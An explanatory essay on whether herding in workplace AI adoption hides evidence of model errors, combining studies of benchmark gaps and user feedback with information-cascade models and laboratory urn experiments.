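# Does herding in workplace AI adoption suppress evidence of model failures?

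## The question and the argument it rests on

Herding is the tendency of people who can see one another's choices to make the same choice. Economists have studied it in finance, medicine and politics, and it may also help explain how generative AI tools spread through offices. This raises the question of whether herding prevents people from learning from the errors that other users catch in these tools.

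The typical unreported failure is small. UNLEASH's *Psychological safety gaps are quietly breaking workplace AI* (2026), an opinion piece about managing staff who use AI, describes an employee who uses a public AI tool to draft a sensitive message about performance. She notices that the model invented a policy detail, rewrites the message and tells no one. The employee is hypothetical, but her habit is fairly common. In interviews for *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), small-business workers in Kenya and Nigeria described checking and repairing AI drafts before they went to clients.

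To everyone else, the message looks like a success for the tool. The recipient gets correct text, the manager sees a job done with AI, and only the employee knows about the invented policy. She holds a *private signal*, which is what one person learns from their own experience. A *public signal* is evidence that everyone can see, such as a published error report. *Aggregation* combines many people's private signals into knowledge that others can use, and in her case it hasn't started.

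### What tests before release leave out

Her observation would matter less if the developer had already found the fault. Developers test models before release, often on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Benchmarks cover some kinds of work better than others. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, mapped 43 benchmarks for AI agents, containing 72,342 tasks, onto a US government catalogue of occupations. The benchmarks reached 56.5% of the catalogue's work domains. Computing and mathematics dominated the examples, though they account for only 7.6% of US employment. Management supplied 1.4% of the examples and legal work 0.3%, although most work in both fields is digital. The benchmarks covered general skills better, at 85.4%. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) examined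 a wider set of 452 public benchmarks and found that they touched 24 of 41 general work activities. The other 17 were physical and managerial, and only the managerial ones matter much for a tool that drafts messages.

A benchmark can also cover a task and still miss the fault. Hua, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, audited all 25 public integration tasks in a software-engineering benchmark called APEX-SWE. In 13 of them, work containing altered or made-up data could pass every test. One task requires a script that uploads a list of users. Six tests check that the script runs and leaves a non-empty file in the right place, but none compares the uploaded rows with the original list. An invented policy in a well-written message is much the same fault. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a general "evaluation gap" between pre-release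 tests and performance in real use, and warns that such tests cannot cover every way a model may fail.

Users see some of what the tests miss, and sometimes only their own account gives it away. Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026), in *MonitrLLM*, had 26 college students log ChatGPT conversations for two weeks, with notes on what they wanted and how it went. Satisfaction averaged 4.19 out of 5, yet 45 of the 194 usable conversations had failed at the student's task. One student sent 16 follow-up messages, rated the conversation 4, and wrote in the note that the answers were wrong about a tenth of the time. Neither the transcript nor the rating showed a failure. (The students chose which conversations to submit, so 45 in 194 is no estimate of how often ChatGPT fails.)

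User reports would matter less if a better model could find these problems without them. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had a large model revise faulty answers from real conversations, with and without seeing the user's complaint. It resolved the issue 89% of the time with the complaint and 70% without. Human annotators agreed only weakly with the automated scoring on these conversations, so the size of the gap is uncertain. In a cleaner test with planted errors and simulated feedback, the figures were 96% and 86%. In the real conversations where only the revision made with feedback had solved the problem, an automated judge preferred that revision just 34% of the time. User observations are therefore partly redundant, but automated evaluation also has difficulty recognising the part that isn't.

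### Five premises

The argument that herding suppresses this evidence runs as follows.

1. Workers meet errors in AI output and notice some of them.
2. Colleagues can see that a person uses the tool, but not the errors that person met.
3. Seeing others use the tool, or coming under pressure to use it, outweighs a person's own bad experience, so the person carries on.
4. Noticed errors therefore show neither in what people do nor in what they tell others.
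5. No other channel carries those errors to someone who could act on them.

If all five hold, hundreds of people in a firm can each know of a fault while the firm knows nothing.

Premise 3 contains two forces. *Social proof* is the pull of seeing others do something, which makes it feel normal or safe. *Adoption pressure* means rewards for using AI, or penalties for not using it, that apply whatever the user thinks of its quality. A firm that counts AI use in performance reviews exerts adoption pressure even on someone who never sees a colleague use it. Either force can produce a *herd*, a run of people who all make the same choice, for whatever reason. An *information cascade* is a narrower case in which people do best to ignore their private signals and copy earlier choices, so their choices reveal nothing new. Premise 2 matters so much because of a result that *Information Cascades and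 Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) explains, which is that learning continues when people can see one another's signals and stalls when they can see only one another's actions.

Premise 1 is the safest of the five, though it is easy to read too much into the evidence for it. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025, and 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. But people who did not use the tools gave broadly similar answers. The belief that AI errs is common knowledge by now, so holding it does not show that someone has a private signal, which would mean having caught the AI in a particular error. Some respondents did describe catching such errors, including references that did not exist.

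Premises 2 and 3 assume that AI use is visible and that visible use encourages more of it, but neither is guaranteed. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) reports a field experiment on an online labour platform that varied whether others could see how much a worker relied on AI. Being observed could deter workers from using AI, because they feared that relying on it would signal a lack of confidence in their own judgment. Where that fear is strong, people hide their use and colleagues have less to imitate.

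The weakest step is the "therefore" in premise 4. Workers who keep using a tool don't show their dissatisfaction by giving it up, but they can still complain about it. Something else would have to keep them quiet, and it may have nothing to do with colleagues. *Feedback by Design* (2026) found that users of chat assistants often abandoned an exchange that had drifted off course instead of correcting it, and that under deadline pressure they passed on output with minimal checking. A person working alone would have the same reasons to do both.

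Premise 5 is false as a universal claim, though it may be true of most small errors. Public databases do miss them. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm from AI, relies mostly on news stories, so it would miss an invented policy that someone deletes before sending the message. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,256 incidents in the database up to November 2025 and classed 286 as having happened at work.

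Other errors do come to light. In the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, complained that it had got worse. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes. One introduced a bug that discarded the model's earlier reasoning at every later turn once a session had been idle for more than an hour. The bug passed code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. At first the company struggled to tell the complaints from normal variation in feedback, and its evaluations did not reproduce the faults. Users made the diagnosis possible by sending reports through a feedback command or posting reproducible examples online. The faults lay in the product around the model, and programmers are probably better than most workers at describing a malfunction. Still, users' private signals did accumulate in this case, and the company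 acted on them.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A firm has 1,000 workers, each of whom does 20 tasks a week with the same AI tool. Five per cent of the outputs contain an error, so the workers meet 1,000 errors a week. The *notice rate*, the share of a tool's errors that its users recognise as errors, is 40%. The *report rate*, the share of noticed errors that users record where others can learn of them, is 2%. Then:

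recorded errors = errors met × notice rate × report rate = 1,000 × 0.40 × 0.02 = 8

Workers notice 400 errors and record 8. Management sees one report for every 2,500 tasks, while the tool errs once in every 20.

A second firm could also get 8 reports if its workers noticed almost no failures but reported many of those they did notice.

| | First firm | Second firm |
|---|---|---|
| Errors met per week | 1,000 | 1,000 |
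| Notice rate | 40% | 2% |
| Errors noticed | 400 | 20 |
| Report rate | 2% | 40% |
| Errors recorded | 8 | 8 |
| Recorded if workers reported everything they noticed | 400 | 20 |
| Recorded if workers noticed every error | 20 | 400 |

The last two rows show why the difference matters. Workers at the first firm already know of 400 errors, so it should make reporting quicker or safer. The second firm would get at most 20 reports a week even with a perfect reporting system. It needs more *verification* (checking an AI output before relying on it), which requires time or better tools.

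Nobody could tell the two firms apart by their number of reports, or tell either from a third firm whose tool makes only 20 errors a week, all of which the workers notice. To learn which case it is in, a firm would have to check a random sample of outputs for errors, then ask the people who used those outputs which errors they had noticed. UNLEASH advises leaders to be suspicious when reports suddenly stop while use is growing, and the arithmetic supports that advice.

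When few errors are reported, recurring faults are also harder to spot. If one fault caused 50 of the 1,000 weekly errors, the first firm would expect two reports of it every five weeks, and each might well look like an isolated error.

*Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) allows a rough check on the invented report rate of 2%. It studied 372 developers at Google who used an internal coding assistant over nine weeks. They clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 0.6% of turns, and in about 2% of conversations. These aren't report rates, because they include praise and count every turn, whether or not anything went wrong. An automated analysis of the developers' prompts found negative sentiment in about 7% of some 36,000 turns, or around 2,500 turns, compared with some 200 ratings of either kind. Negative sentiment is a loose proxy for noticing an error, but the invented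 figure doesn't look absurd. The analysis also points to another possible gap in premise 5, because a developer of AI tools can find complaints in its logs that nobody meant as reports, while colleagues who can't see the logs learn nothing from them.

### What would count as suppression by herding

Adoption figures provide little evidence about any of this because they don't separate trying a tool, continuing to use it, relying on its output unchecked, and reporting its errors. Someone who tries a tool for the first time has little experience of it, so copying colleagues is a sensible way to start. Only people who continue after a bad experience test premise 3. Those who continue may still check the output. In the survey by Kelley and colleagues, 75% of those who answered an open question about checking said that they checked results at least sometimes, though 11% described checking when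 something looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew, a habit that misses plausible inventions. People who check may also not report the errors they find, even if they disclose that they used AI. *Use disclosure* means telling others that AI was involved in a piece of work, while *error disclosure* means telling them that the AI got something wrong. The employee in the opening case could have labelled her message as AI-assisted without telling anyone about the invented policy.

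A herd also does not reduce the number of reports simply by growing. If use spread from 300 workers to 1,000 and the rates in the example stayed the same, recorded errors would rise from 2.4 a week to 8. Herding suppresses evidence only if seeing colleagues use the tool lowers one of those rates, or keeps people relying on a tool that their own experience would have led them to drop.

A clean test would give workers the same tool with the same known errors, record which errors each worker noticed, and hold the rewards for use and the effort of reporting constant. Only what workers learn about their colleagues' use would vary. If those who see heavy use more often stay silent about errors they noticed, or more often keep relying on the tool, herding is suppressing the evidence. If both groups are equally silent, the cause is more likely effort or fear. If silence appears only where managers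 reward use, the cause is adoption pressure, and if workers never noticed the errors, the problem is verification. Workers could also encounter *correlated errors*, which many users see because they rely on the same model. Two colleagues who get the same made-up policy from their tools may each take the other's draft as confirmation, though neither copied the other.

Research on product reviews already includes experiments close to this design. Möller-Herm, Gottschalk and Mafael (2025), in *To post or not to post*, ran seven experiments on how people decide whether to post a review when their opinion differs from most earlier ratings. People who seldom posted were reluctant to contradict the majority, while frequent posters preferred to post when they disagreed with it. Most workers have probably never reported an AI error, so they may be closer to the reluctant group, but reviewing headphones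 or pyjamas is very different from reporting errors in a tool that one's manager has paid for. If the pattern does carry over, a visible majority would discourage occasional reporters and encourage habitual ones, and the eight reports in the example might all come from the same two or three people.

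## Information cascades: how imitation stops evidence from accumulating

Two papers from 1992 independently showed that sensible people who watch one another can all settle on the same mistake. Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, considered people who choose in turn and found that they end up copying earlier choices instead of using what they know themselves. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, reduced the choice to adopting or rejecting something, and named the phenomenon an informational cascade. In one of their examples, a referee learns that two other journals have already rejected the paper he is reviewing. He can't judge its quality perfectly, so the earlier rejections should make him more inclined to reject it too.

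Their simplest version applies easily to an office, and the whole argument about suppressed evidence depends on one step in it.

### The model, one person at a time

A firm offers its workers an AI tool that is equally likely to be good or bad. The workers decide whether to adopt it in a fixed order, once each, and everyone sees all the earlier decisions. Before deciding, each worker gets one private signal, such as an afternoon's trial that goes well or badly. The signal is correct with probability p, which is 0.7 in what follows. Everyone gains the same from choosing correctly, and nobody cares about fitting in.

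Ann decides first. She has only her own trial to go on, so she adopts the tool if the trial went well and rejects it if it went badly. Her decision therefore reveals how her trial went.

Bob sees that Ann adopted. If his trial also went well, he adopts. If it went badly, his evidence and hers cancel out and the odds are even again, so he tosses a coin.

Carol sees two adoptions, which happen with probability 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3/2) = 0.595 if the tool is good and 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7/2) = 0.195 if it is bad. Before she considers her own trial, the odds are therefore about 3 to 1 that the tool is good, a probability of 75%. If her trial went badly, the odds drop to about 1.3 to 1, or 57%, because a bad trial is 0.7/0.3 = 2.33 times as likely with a bad tool as with a good one. The tool is still more likely good than bad, so Carol adopts it. She would also have adopted it after a good trial, so her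 choice no longer depends on what she learned, and she is in an information cascade.

Dan can work out that Carol would have adopted whatever her trial showed, so he learns nothing about her trial from her choice. He faces the same 75% that she did and ignores his own trial for the same reason, as does everyone after him. Two early rejections would have started a cascade of rejection in the same way. If Ann and Bob had made different choices, the two would have cancelled out and Carol would have been in Ann's position. A cascade starts only when one side is two ahead, which usually happens quickly.

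If the tool is good, the first pair of workers starts a correct cascade 59.5% of the time and a wrong one 19.5% of the time. In the other 21% of cases the next pair starts afresh with the same chances. Adding up all the pairs gives:

P(correct cascade) = p(p + 1) / (2(1 − p + p²)) = 1.19 / 1.58 ≈ 0.75

The figure is the same for a bad tool. A worker who relied only on their own trial would be right 70% of the time, so watching colleagues adds about five percentage points. If workers shared their trial results instead, the majority verdict of 25 trials would be right about 98% of the time, and with hundreds it would almost certainly be right. In their later survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues show that a herd of this kind always captures less than half of the possible gain from pooling, however accurate the signals. At p = 0.7 it captures less than a fifth.

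In a hypothetical firm of 1,000 people, nearly everyone would adopt a bad tool about one time in four. About 700 of them would use it despite having had a bad trial. None of them would have reasoned badly, but their choices alone would not reveal the 700 bad trials.

### Details that change the numbers

The coin toss matters more than it seems to. *Incentivizing Work to Be Reviewed* uses the same kind of cascade without a coin toss. A person whose own signal exactly offsets the social evidence acts on that signal instead.

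*Incentivizing Work to Be Reviewed* (2026) applies that rule to a sequence of reviewers. Under it, two matching choices always mean two matching signals, so the chance of a correct cascade rises noticeably, to p²/(p² + (1 − p)²).

| Accuracy of one trial | Correct cascade, ties settled by coin | Correct cascade, ties settled by own trial |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 57% | 60% |
| 70% | 75% | 84% |
| 80% | 86% | 94% |
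| 90% | 94% | 99% |

So the 75% is not fixed. If Bob trusts his own bad afternoon slightly more than he should, he always acts on it, and the people after him are better informed. Bikhchandani and colleagues argue more generally that people who overrate their own evidence help others by revealing it. The table also shows that imitation adds least where evidence is weakest. At 55% accuracy, the third person is already in a cascade about three times in four, and the herd is barely more reliable than one person.

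Who goes first matters too. Suppose Ann is the office's AI enthusiast and her trial is right 71% of the time, against 70% for everyone else. Bob and everyone after him should then defer to her even when their own trials disagree. The whole firm is then right 71% of the time, compared with 75% if Ann were slightly less expert. The survey mentions an old remedy, which is to have junior members vote before senior ones. Judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in this order, and some courts in the US Navy still do. Firms that roll out AI through well-known internal champions instead have their most influential users go first.

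### How little it takes to break a cascade

In this model, adoptions after Carol's add no evidence, so a thousand adoptions provide no more evidence than the same two decisions that three users relied on. One public signal as informative as a single worker's trial can therefore break the cascade, even when the herd is large.

Suppose p = 0.7 and someone publishes a credible account of a bad trial. Belief in the tool falls from 75% to 57%. If the next worker's own trial goes badly, her belief falls to 36%, and if it goes well, it returns to 75%. Her choice therefore depends on her trial again, and others can learn from it. This breaks the cascade, though it doesn't necessarily reverse the herd. In 1992 Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated the effect of occasional public signals on 1,000 people whose own signals were 75% accurate. The chance of ending in the correct cascade rose from 81%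 with no public signals to 86% with an average of one, and to 98% with an average of ten.

They also describe a possible real case. In a New Mexico village of 84 growers, a new hybrid corn yielded three times as much as the old seed, and adoption went from nothing in 1945 to 60% in 1947. Two years later it was down to 3%, because the villagers had decided that the corn tasted worse. Yield was easy to see from outside and taste came out only in use, which is roughly how speed and accuracy differ in AI-written work. (The villagers presumably also talked to one another, so this may not have been a cascade in the strict sense.)

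Because cascades are fragile, a few good reports of AI errors could undo a great deal of imitation. But the reports have to exist, and people have to know how little evidence the herd rests on. Someone who mistakes ten adoptions for ten independent good trials will put the odds in the tool's favour at nearly 5,000 to 1, when the true figure is about 3 to 1, and one bad report will barely reduce her confidence. The survey covers several models of this error, known as correlation neglect, in which a wrong herd grows more confident over time. Herds that rest on rewards and penalties are also harder to break, because new evidence about the tool leaves the penalties in place. *Self-correcting Information Cascades*, by Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues, reports that cascades in long laboratory runs repeatedly collapsed and re-formed, which suggests that real ones are fragile too.

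### Visible results and better reviews

Workers see their colleagues' finished work as well as which tools they adopt, but bad results may not be enough to end a bad choice. *Taking the road less traveled by* (Cao, Han and Hirshleifer, 2011) models people who learn how all earlier choices turned out and still often converge on poor decisions.

An earlier version, *Taking the Road Less Traveled* (Cao and Hirshleifer, 2002), has a simple example that shows why. Put in terms of workplace tools, workers choose between a current tool that everybody knows is worth 1 and a new tool that is worth either 0 or 2. They start out slightly pessimistic about the new tool, but one good signal would be enough to make it the better bet. The first worker gets a bad signal and stays with the current tool. The second gets a good signal, but it only cancels the first worker's bad one, so the initial pessimism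 stands and he stays too. Everyone after him reasons in the same way. They all see the current tool keep delivering 1 but learn nothing from this about the new one, so if the new tool is worth 2, nobody ever finds out.

In that example, one person trying the new tool would answer the question. When results are noisy, which is more realistic, a group can try both options many times and still settle on the worse one. But Cao and colleagues also found that a wrong herd has some chance of ending without any outside shock, because results keep arriving.

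Herding toward a faulty AI tool should be easier to correct than herding away from a good one, because only people who use a tool keep producing evidence about it. Conlon, Healy and Yoon, in *Information Cascades with Informative Ratings*, similarly point out that once buyers stay away from a product, no new ratings arrive to correct a mistake. But use of a faulty tool corrects the herd only if others can see the actual results. When users quietly repair errors, like the invented policy, the tool appears to have worked, which encourages others to keep using it.

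Accurate reviews do not always solve this. In *Quantifying the utility of imperfect reviews in stopping information cascades*, Le, Subramanian and Berry (2016) studied reviews left by earlier adopters. They found that more precise reviews can even make a wrong cascade more likely, according to the survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues. The survey's general explanation is that better public information leads people to drop their private signals sooner, so less new evidence comes in afterwards.

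The effect is easy to reproduce in the office model. Suppose that the firm publishes one evaluation of the tool before Ann decides.

- If the evaluation is 69% accurate, Ann's own trial is slightly stronger evidence, so she acts on it and reveals it. Several more people may do the same before a cascade starts. In the long run the firm is right about 80% of the time.
- If the evaluation is 71% accurate, it outweighs Ann's trial, and everyone else's. They all follow it, and the firm is right 71% of the time.

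A better evaluation has lowered the firm's accuracy by nine points. The loss is greatest when the public evidence only just outweighs a single private signal. An evaluation that was 95% accurate would beat both, so the risk comes from mediocre evidence, such as a short pilot or a vendor's benchmark. In 1992, however, Bikhchandani and colleagues showed that once a cascade has begun, any further public information makes people better off, because their choices no longer reveal anything that it could crowd out.

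More hopefully, Besbes and Scarsini (2018) found in *On Information Distortions in Online Ratings* that fully rational consumers learn a product's true quality when they can see the entire history of reviews, but few firms keep a comparable record of what their workers thought of each AI output.

### When evidence costs something

So far, every worker has had a trial that took no time or effort. Suppose instead that a trial takes a little time, perhaps an hour of careful checking, and each worker decides whether to do one.

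Ann has no other evidence, so a trial raises her chance of choosing correctly from 50% to 70%, and she runs one if it takes little effort. Bob sees her choice and can copy it, which makes him right 70% of the time. If he also runs a trial, it will agree with Ann's 58% of the time, in which case they are right 84.5% of the time. The other 42% of the time the two trials disagree, and his chance is 50%. His overall chance is 0.58 × 0.845 + 0.42 × 0.5 = 0.70, the same as if he had just copied Ann. Since a trial wouldn't improve his odds, he has no reason to run one, however little effort it takes. He copies Ann, and so does everyone after him, which leaves a thousand people relying on her one afternoon of testing.

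This result is worse than the basic cascade because nobody after Ann has any evidence that a survey could collect. In the basic cascade, 700 people had evidence against a bad tool.

The basic model exaggerates how quickly this happens, but the conclusion holds in richer models. Bikhchandani and colleagues review several in which people could eventually learn the truth if signals were free, either because some signals are extremely strong or because choices vary finely enough to reveal them. Even a small cost of acquiring a signal stops this learning, unless there are always some people who face almost no cost. As the crowd's opinion becomes more reliable, an additional signal becomes less valuable, until it is worth less than it costs.

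Unlike Bob, AI users often check an output because they need it to be right, whatever they think of the tool overall, and they learn about the tool in the process. Some errors are obvious without checking. The costly-signal result therefore applies best to deliberate evaluation, such as comparing two tools or auditing a sample of old work, where a worker would put in all the effort and colleagues would get most of the benefit.

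One way to reduce the problem is to stop some people from copying. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that everyone who decides later benefits if a few early people decide without seeing what others chose. Few independent people may be needed. In *How fragile are information cascades?*, Peres, Rácz and colleagues (2017) let the person in position t rely on private information alone with probability c/t, where c is a constant, and otherwise act on the crowd's evidence. Wrong cascades then die out, and the chance of error shrinks in proportion to 1/t. If c were 1, only seven or eight of the first thousand people would have to ignore the crowd. A firm could imitate this by giving a tool to a few separate teams and collecting their verdicts before they discuss it with each other.

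### How well the assumptions fit AI tools

In the model, each worker makes one irreversible choice between two options and never speaks to the others. Real users of AI tools can change their minds, have more options and talk to one another, but only some of these differences help evidence accumulate.

**Degrees of use.** Real workers can use a tool for everything, for first drafts, or for the occasional email. This should weaken the prediction, because with enough levels of use, any difference in people's experience shows in how much they use the tool. But adding only a few options can hide more evidence. Bikhchandani and colleagues give an example with p = 0.7 in which people choose no, half or full use, and the penalty grows with the square of the distance from the right answer. Ann now picks half whether her trial went well or badly, because either extreme is too risky. Her choice reveals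 nothing, so everyone after her also picks half. With five options instead of three, her choice would reveal her trial's result, and the herd's typical error would fall from 0.5 to less than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

"Use it, but be careful" is a middle option of this kind, and many people with quite different experiences could settle on it. Colleagues also rarely see how heavily someone relies on a tool. If they see only whether she uses it, they still observe a yes-or-no choice, and the prediction still holds.

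Someone who visibly quits a popular tool has probably seen something serious, and the survey describes models in which people benefit from following such a dissenter for that reason. But quitting an AI tool is usually invisible, and a dashboard that counts everyone who has ever logged in will never show it.

The survey includes a model in which people see how many others have adopted a tool but not how many have faced the choice. In a large population, everyone then ends up adopting, whether the tool is good or bad. If people know roughly how many others chose before them, a low count of adopters becomes evidence against the tool, and a herd can form for or against adopting it. Office workers are closer to this second situation because they usually know how many colleagues they have and when the tool arrived. An experiment by Cavatorta, Guarino and Huck also gives some reason to doubt that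 everyone would adopt. Their subjects saw how many others had invested but not how many had declined, and herds of investors formed less often than the theory implied. Still, hidden quitting biases the visible record towards adoption, and to that extent helps a wrong herd survive.

Sharing every private signal would prevent a cascade, but people in an office ordinarily share much less. Cao and Hirshleifer found that wrong cascades can last forever even when everyone hears the private signal of the person just before them. They also considered a case where people can pay a small fee to learn everything their predecessor knew. Eventually the crowd's choice becomes reliable enough that someone decides not to pay, and the chain of information breaks. If people pass on only a verdict, such as "it's good", the verdicts work exactly as adoptions do in the original model, and opinions cascade too.

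*Social Learning with Questions* (Schoenebeck, Su and Subramanian, 2018) proves that a group can eventually learn the truth if each person asks the previous one a single, precise yes-or-no question. Roughly, during a run of adoptions, people pass along whether a certain number of good trials in a row has occurred. Such streaks are common with a good tool and rare with a bad one. If enough people go by without a streak, someone eventually concludes that the tool is probably bad and declines to adopt it. The scheme requires everyone to follow the same rules, and it assumes that asking takes no effort and that answers are honest. Schoenebeck and colleagues consider honesty natural because the person answering has already made her choice and gains nothing by lying. But a worker may have a reason to lie if the truth is that she nearly sent a client a policy the tool had invented.

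So talk can stop a cascade, but only if people share specific experiences. The model leaves out conversations, such as Carol mentioning her bad trial at lunch, so it gives no reason to expect that people will share these experiences unprompted or that they will keep quiet about errors.

**Repeated use** is the departure that weakens the prediction most. Carol had one trial, while a real user gets new evidence with every task. Her colleagues' adoptions favored the tool by odds of only 3 to 1, and two bad trials of her own would have outweighed them.

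A single error is weaker evidence than a bad trial, since good tools make errors too. Suppose a good tool errs in 5% of tasks and a bad one in 10%, and workers notice 40% of errors. Each noticed error then doubles the odds that the tool is bad, and each task without one reduces those odds by about 2%. A worker who does 20 tasks a week with the bad tool and keeps an accurate tally would typically need about seven weeks to outweigh what Carol inferred from Ann and Bob. A worker who noticed only 4% of errors would need about 72 weeks. Few people keep such a tally, and repeated errors from a single fault are weaker evidence than this calculation assumes. Even so, a pure information cascade looks plausible in the first weeks after a tool arrives and much less plausible among experienced users who have noticed many of its errors. If they keep using it, either they find it useful despite its errors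 or they have some reason other than their colleagues' example.

Updates weaken cascades further. Carol was impressed by adoptions of the tool as it was then. Bikhchandani and colleagues explain that the possibility of a change can break a cascade even if nothing has changed. In the office model, the next worker relies on her own trial again if she thinks there is more than about a 21% chance that an update has reset the tool's quality, for better or worse. AI developers replace their models often enough that she could reasonably suspect this several times a year.

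The survey describes a model by Andrew Caplin and John Leahy, published in 1994, that comes fairly close to these conditions. In it, firms run projects they can abandon, receive new private signals as they go, and see what other firms do. For a long time the firms continue their projects while each privately accumulates evidence. Then one or two quit, the others realise that their doubts were widely shared, and many quit at about the same time. Wrong cascades do not last in this model, because the firms eventually know enough to choose correctly, but an observer would see only steady use until firms began to quit.

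## Laboratory tests of whether people follow others against their own evidence

In the office model, Carol adopts a tool because two colleagues adopted it, even though it failed her own trial. Economists have tested this prediction since the 1990s, mostly using balls drawn from urns in place of trials. Their subjects often follow others against their own evidence, but would earn more money if they did so more often.

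### The urn experiment

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, ran the classic version of this test. Alevy, Haigh and List (2007), in *Information Cascades*, later repeated it with few changes, using five or six players, a die and a bag. In the experiment, urn A holds two balls marked *a* and one marked *b*, while urn B holds two marked *b* and one marked *a*.

1. The experimenter rolls the die out of sight to pick an urn, with equal chances, and tips its contents into the bag.
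2. The players come up one at a time, in random order. Each privately draws a ball, looks at it and puts it back.
3. Each player guesses which urn it is. The experimenter announces the guess to everyone, but not the ball.
4. After the last guess, the experimenter reveals the urn and pays those who were right. The group plays 15 rounds.

A single ball indicates the correct urn two times out of three. If the first two players guess A and the third draws a *b*, she is in Carol's position and should guess A, even though her own ball suggests B. Unlike an observer in an office, the experimenter knows what each player drew and can tell when someone has ignored a private signal.

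Anderson and Holt found that rational cascades formed in most of the rounds where they were possible. Alevy and colleagues tested students with these urns. In 52 cases, the better bet was to follow others against the ball the student had drawn, and the students did so in 47 of them.

Other researchers doubted that such subjects were weighing the evidence. *Informational cascades in the laboratory* (Huck and Oechssler, 1999) compared its own subjects' guesses with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising odds as evidence comes in. The rule "follow your own signal" explained the guesses much better than Bayes' rule did.

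### How much weight people give their own evidence

*Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010), the largest early attempt to settle the question, pooled 13 experiments with 2,813 participants and 29,923 decisions. Many participants faced the same situation, with the same earlier guesses and the same private signal. For each situation, Weizsäcker compared how often a guess against the signal would have been right with how often people made that guess.

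People who judged the odds correctly would go against their own signal whenever it was more likely wrong than right, but the average player did so only when the odds against the signal exceeded 2 to 1. When following others would have paid more, most choices were wrong. In those situations, according to Weizsäcker's working paper, players earned 53% of the possible payoffs, barely more than they would have by choosing at random.

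Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, objected to how he estimated what each choice was worth. His counts depended partly on how people behaved, which a researcher has to estimate from data, and partly on luck in drawing the balls. Suppose 12 first players draw an *a*, and by bad luck the ball misleads 7 of them. The counts then imply that a first player should guess against her ball, although she knows it is right two times out of three. Four of the experimental treatments in his data produced results like this. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues also applied his method to simulated players who understood the odds but sometimes chose badly, and the method made these players look biased against following others.

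They then repeated the analysis with the true probabilities, on a slightly different collection of 30,683 decisions. The bias shrank but did not disappear. People contradicted their own signal half the time once its chance of being wrong reached 61%, rather than the 68% found in the original analysis. When following others was the better choice, people did so 60% of the time, compared with 44% in the original analysis. When their own signal was the better guide, they followed it 92% of the time.

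Ziegelmeyer and colleagues also report that when following others was the best choice, people earned 87% of what it would have brought. This figure isn't directly comparable with Weizsäcker's 53%, because the two use different scales. The gain from following others was usually small. The corrected figures imply that the best choice won a little over 60% of the time, so choosing by coin toss would have earned about 80% as much as the best choice, only a little less than the subjects earned.

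The remaining bias may also depend on the experiment. The same three researchers collected almost 20,000 observations in a single experiment and found almost no tendency to overweight one's own signal. By contrast, *Social information use and social information waste* (2021) reviewed five kinds of experimental task and counted at least 45 studies in which people clearly gave others' information too little weight. According to *Learning Through Imitation* (Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues, 2026), De Filippis and colleagues found that people overweight their own signal only when it conflicts with what others have done, as it does for a worker who has caught an error in a tool that everyone else uses.

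People are more willing to follow others who all agree. According to Weizsäcker's online appendix, when all earlier players had made the same guess, the next few mostly kept to their own signals, but later players were relatively quick to join the majority. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues think they joined because a unanimous record is stronger evidence, not because it is easier to interpret.

### Lone wolves and herd animals

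The urn experiment is better at detecting people who rely too much on their own evidence than people who copy others too readily. From the third player on, the majority is usually worth following, so someone who copies out of habit looks rational. *Lone wolf or herd animal?* (Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko, 2021) presents an experiment designed to detect both mistakes.

Groups of nine guessed which of two states was true, and each person had a private signal that was 70% accurate. The state could then change. Before guessing again, each person chose between a fresh private signal and a look at everyone's earlier guesses. When the state had a 90% chance of staying the same, the earlier majority was right about the current state 82% of the time, so looking at the earlier guesses was better. When that chance was 60%, the majority was right only 58% of the time, so the private signal was better.

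Just over 63% of subjects chose the better source in more than three-quarters of their decisions. Another 19% were "lone wolves", who chose the private signal more than three-quarters of the time even though it was often the worse source. The 17% who were "herd animals" chose other people's guesses that often, even though those were often the worse source. Duffy and colleagues are unsure whether these are lasting preferences or simple errors. Either way, people can tend to trust themselves on average while a sizeable group mostly copies others.

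Other designs have produced too much following. In the experiment by Cavatorta and colleagues where only investments were visible, people in groups of 10 or 19 who saw no investments usually declined to invest, many of them despite a good signal. Agranov and colleagues describe an experiment by Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker in which four people moved at a time. Each group of four had seen the same earlier choices, so their decisions partly repeated the same evidence. Subjects failed to allow for this and would have earned more by ignoring everybody else. A department that starts using a tool all at once could create the same false impression of independent agreement.

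### Traders and students

Most of these subjects were students, who may differ from professionals experienced in judging evidence. Alevy and colleagues therefore tested 55 traders from the floor of the Chicago Board of Trade alongside 54 students. The professionals were better at judging the quality of public signals, according to the published abstract. The full working paper adds that the professionals followed Bayes' rule less often than the students.

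| | Students | Traders |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses consistent with Bayes' rule | 81% | 75% |
| Followed others against their own ball when Bayes' rule favoured it | 61% | 49% |
| Cascade decisions that turned out wrong, in the harder version | 25 of 99 | 8 of 66 |

The two groups earned about the same and did not differ significantly in how often they joined cascades overall, but the difference in wrong cascades in the harder version was statistically significant.

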